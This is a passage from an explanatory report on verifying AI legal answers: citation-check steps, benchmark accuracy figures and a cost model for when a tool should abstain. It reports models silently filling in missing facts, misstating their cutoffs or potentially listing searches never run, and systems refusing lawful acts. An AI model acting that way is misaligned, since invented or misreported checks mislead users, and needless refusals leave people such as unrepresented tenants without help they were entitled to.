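2. **Read the passage.** The court itself, and not a party or a dissenting judge, must say what the answer claims. The opinion passes again, because it did declare Oregon's law invalid.
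3. **Check its later treatment.** The opinion fails, because the circuit vacated it in March 2024.
4. **Check the date and place.** The system needs to know when and where the recording took place and which court would hear the case. An Oregon state court wouldn't have to follow the Ninth Circuit anyway.
5. **Search for contrary authority.** This should find the 2025 ruling that upheld the law, even if the third check missed the order that vacated the opinion.

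The order saves work because researching the later history of an invented case is pointless. But a system that stops after two checks will approve this answer.

Software can already do most of the first check. In Liu and colleagues' test, every model but the smallest found more than 80 percent of the invented cases and mismatched names when run as an agent. False alarms are a bigger problem. The GPT-5 agent caught 84.4 percent of planted errors of all types, but only 40.8 percent of its flags were right. Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) running Opus 4.8 caught 62.8 percent, and 76.1 percent of its flags were right. Page references are much harder to check, partly because many free copies of opinions lack page numbers. The first check is easier in Canada, where one free database has almost complete coverage of court decisions since 2001.

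The second check is close to reliable when the model has the whole opinion. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave seven models decisions of New York's highest court and 3,396 short claims about them. Gemini 3 Flash was right 97 percent of the time, and five of the others scored at least 90 percent. A language model wrote the claims, so real errors in briefs may be harder to spot. On average, the models accepted 4.3 percent of the claims that the decision contradicted and 15.4 percent of those it didn't address. They also had some trouble telling a majority opinion from a dissent.

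Some of these errors came from the models' own legal knowledge. One decision mentioned only a violation of "Vehicle and Traffic Law § 600 (2) (a)", and several models accepted the claim that the case involved leaving the scene of an accident with injuries. The section does cover that offense, but the decision didn't say so. The inference is harmless there, but if the section had since been rewritten, models making the same kind of inference would apply the wrong rule to the case. Only 8 of the 3,396 claims were misjudged by all seven models, which is another reason to use a second model.

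Nothing comparable supports automating the third check. The best model in Demir and Canbaz's earlier test missed 9 of 30 precedents that had lost their force, even though each prompt included the part of the later decision that discussed the precedent. CourtListener doesn't record whether a case is still good law. Commercial citators do, but they make mistakes, so someone has to read the later decision that a flag points to.

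The fourth check is only partly reliable. A system that has the date of the decisive event and a complete record of a statute's versions can choose the right text by comparing dates. Software can also store which courts bind which. But working out which event is decisive takes legal judgment, and a web search may not find the right text. Chae and colleagues report that after South Korea split its fire-safety code in 2022, search engines often still ranked pages with the old code highest because people had clicked on them so often.

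The fifth check is the hardest to automate because it has no clear stopping point. If a system's searches find no contrary ruling, one may still exist outside the database. The system should report what it searched and leave open whether contrary authority exists.

### How much to answer

The following example uses invented numbers. A tool receives 1,000 questions about whether an act is lawful and sorts them by confidence. If it answered all of them, it would be wrong on 3 percent of the 500 high-confidence questions, 15 percent of the 300 medium ones and 40 percent of the 200 low ones.

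| The tool answers | Answers given | Wrong answers | Share of answers that are wrong | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every question | 1,000 | 140 | 14% | 0 |
| High and medium confidence | 800 | 60 | 7.5% | 120 |
| High confidence only | 500 | 15 | 3% | 375 |

Declining the low-confidence questions avoids 80 errors and withholds 120 right answers, or 1.5 for each error avoided. Declining the medium-confidence ones as well avoids 45 more errors but withholds another 255 right answers, or almost 6 for each.

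Whether that is worth it depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than a withheld right one. Call that ratio k, and let p be the chance that an answer is wrong. The expected cost of answering is k × p, and the expected cost of declining is 1 − p, so the tool should answer when

p < 1 ÷ (1 + k)

If a wrong answer is 5 times as bad, the limit is about 17 percent, and the tool should answer the medium-confidence questions. If it is 10 times as bad, the limit is 9 percent, and the tool should decline them.

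Demir uses the same kind of ratio to compare wrong citations with needless reviews. Pairing Gemini with pplx-decider removed 9.0 wrong citations per 100 questions and added 9.7 needless reviews. The pairing is therefore worthwhile if a wrong citation is more than about 1.1 times as harmful as a needless review, which must be true of nearly any court filing. Demir knows of no measurement of the real ratio. He argues that the lawyer or firm using a tool, not the vendor, should choose how cautious it is.

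Searching again can reduce the trade-off between answering more questions and making fewer errors. If reading the official text cut the error rate on the low-confidence questions from 40 to 5 percent, the tool could answer all 1,000 questions with 70 errors. It would answer more questions than the policy in the second row, with a slightly lower error rate.

The tool's makers also have to allow for chance when they set the threshold. If the table came from a trial, 60 errors in 800 answers would be compatible with a true error rate of about 9 percent, so the makers couldn't safely promise 8 percent. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a method that allows for this by choosing the most permissive threshold at which a cautious estimate of the error rate stays below the promised limit.

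Such a guarantee no longer holds if the law changes in a way the trial questions didn't reflect. Suppose an amendment the model hasn't learned of makes 50 of its correct high-confidence answers wrong. Even under the strictest policy in the table, 65 of 500 answers, or 13 percent, would then be wrong. Raising the threshold wouldn't help much, because the model is as confident of these answers as it was before the amendment. It would have to look up the current law to correct them.

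### The case against declining too often

Declining to answer protects users who can get help elsewhere. But most tenants facing eviction don't have a lawyer, and one who gets no answer may rely on a friend's memory of the old rule. Liu and colleagues warn that people without lawyers may give up on AI altogether if courts punish them for false citations they can't check. Checking can be expensive, since some commercial databases charge up to $100 per search, but lawyers would still have both the AI tools and the means to check their output.

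Declining also carries risk, because the law often attaches consequences to doing nothing. If the German tenant waits for certainty, he may miss the deadline for objecting. An agent that refuses every act whose legality it can't confirm will refuse many lawful ones, including some that may be legally required, such as filing a report on time.

Systems also decline when they should not, as Jev's record shows. Training a model to abstain may not fix this. According to *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, the apparent benefit of such training comes largely from better answers rather than better decisions about when to withhold them.

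When a fact is missing, asking for it is more useful than refusing to answer. Lou and Shin cite a study in which, 41.1 percent of the time, models silently filled in facts that the user had left out. If a chatbot first asked the employee in Portland whether the conversation would take place by phone, it could then give a definite answer.

The system can also answer and state the limits of its answer. It could tell the tenant that an email is enough under the text in force since January 1, 2025, give the date it read that text, and add that it didn't look for court decisions on what counts as text form. If he hasn't objected yet, it could also suggest a signed letter, which satisfies both versions of the rule.

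Such a statement is only as reliable as the record it is based on. Models give the wrong dates for their own cutoffs and could just as easily list a search they never ran, so the software should fill in the dates and checks from its own log. The statement also has to vary with the answer, because if every reply carries the same warning that the law may have changed, the tenant can't tell which answers need checking.

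A caveat is less useful to an agent, because the agent must still decide whether to act. It could go ahead when the act is easy to undo and little doubt remains, and keep a record of what it didn't check. If it hasn't checked the later treatment of its main authority, it should stop and ask a person before doing something irreversible, such as dismissing an employee.
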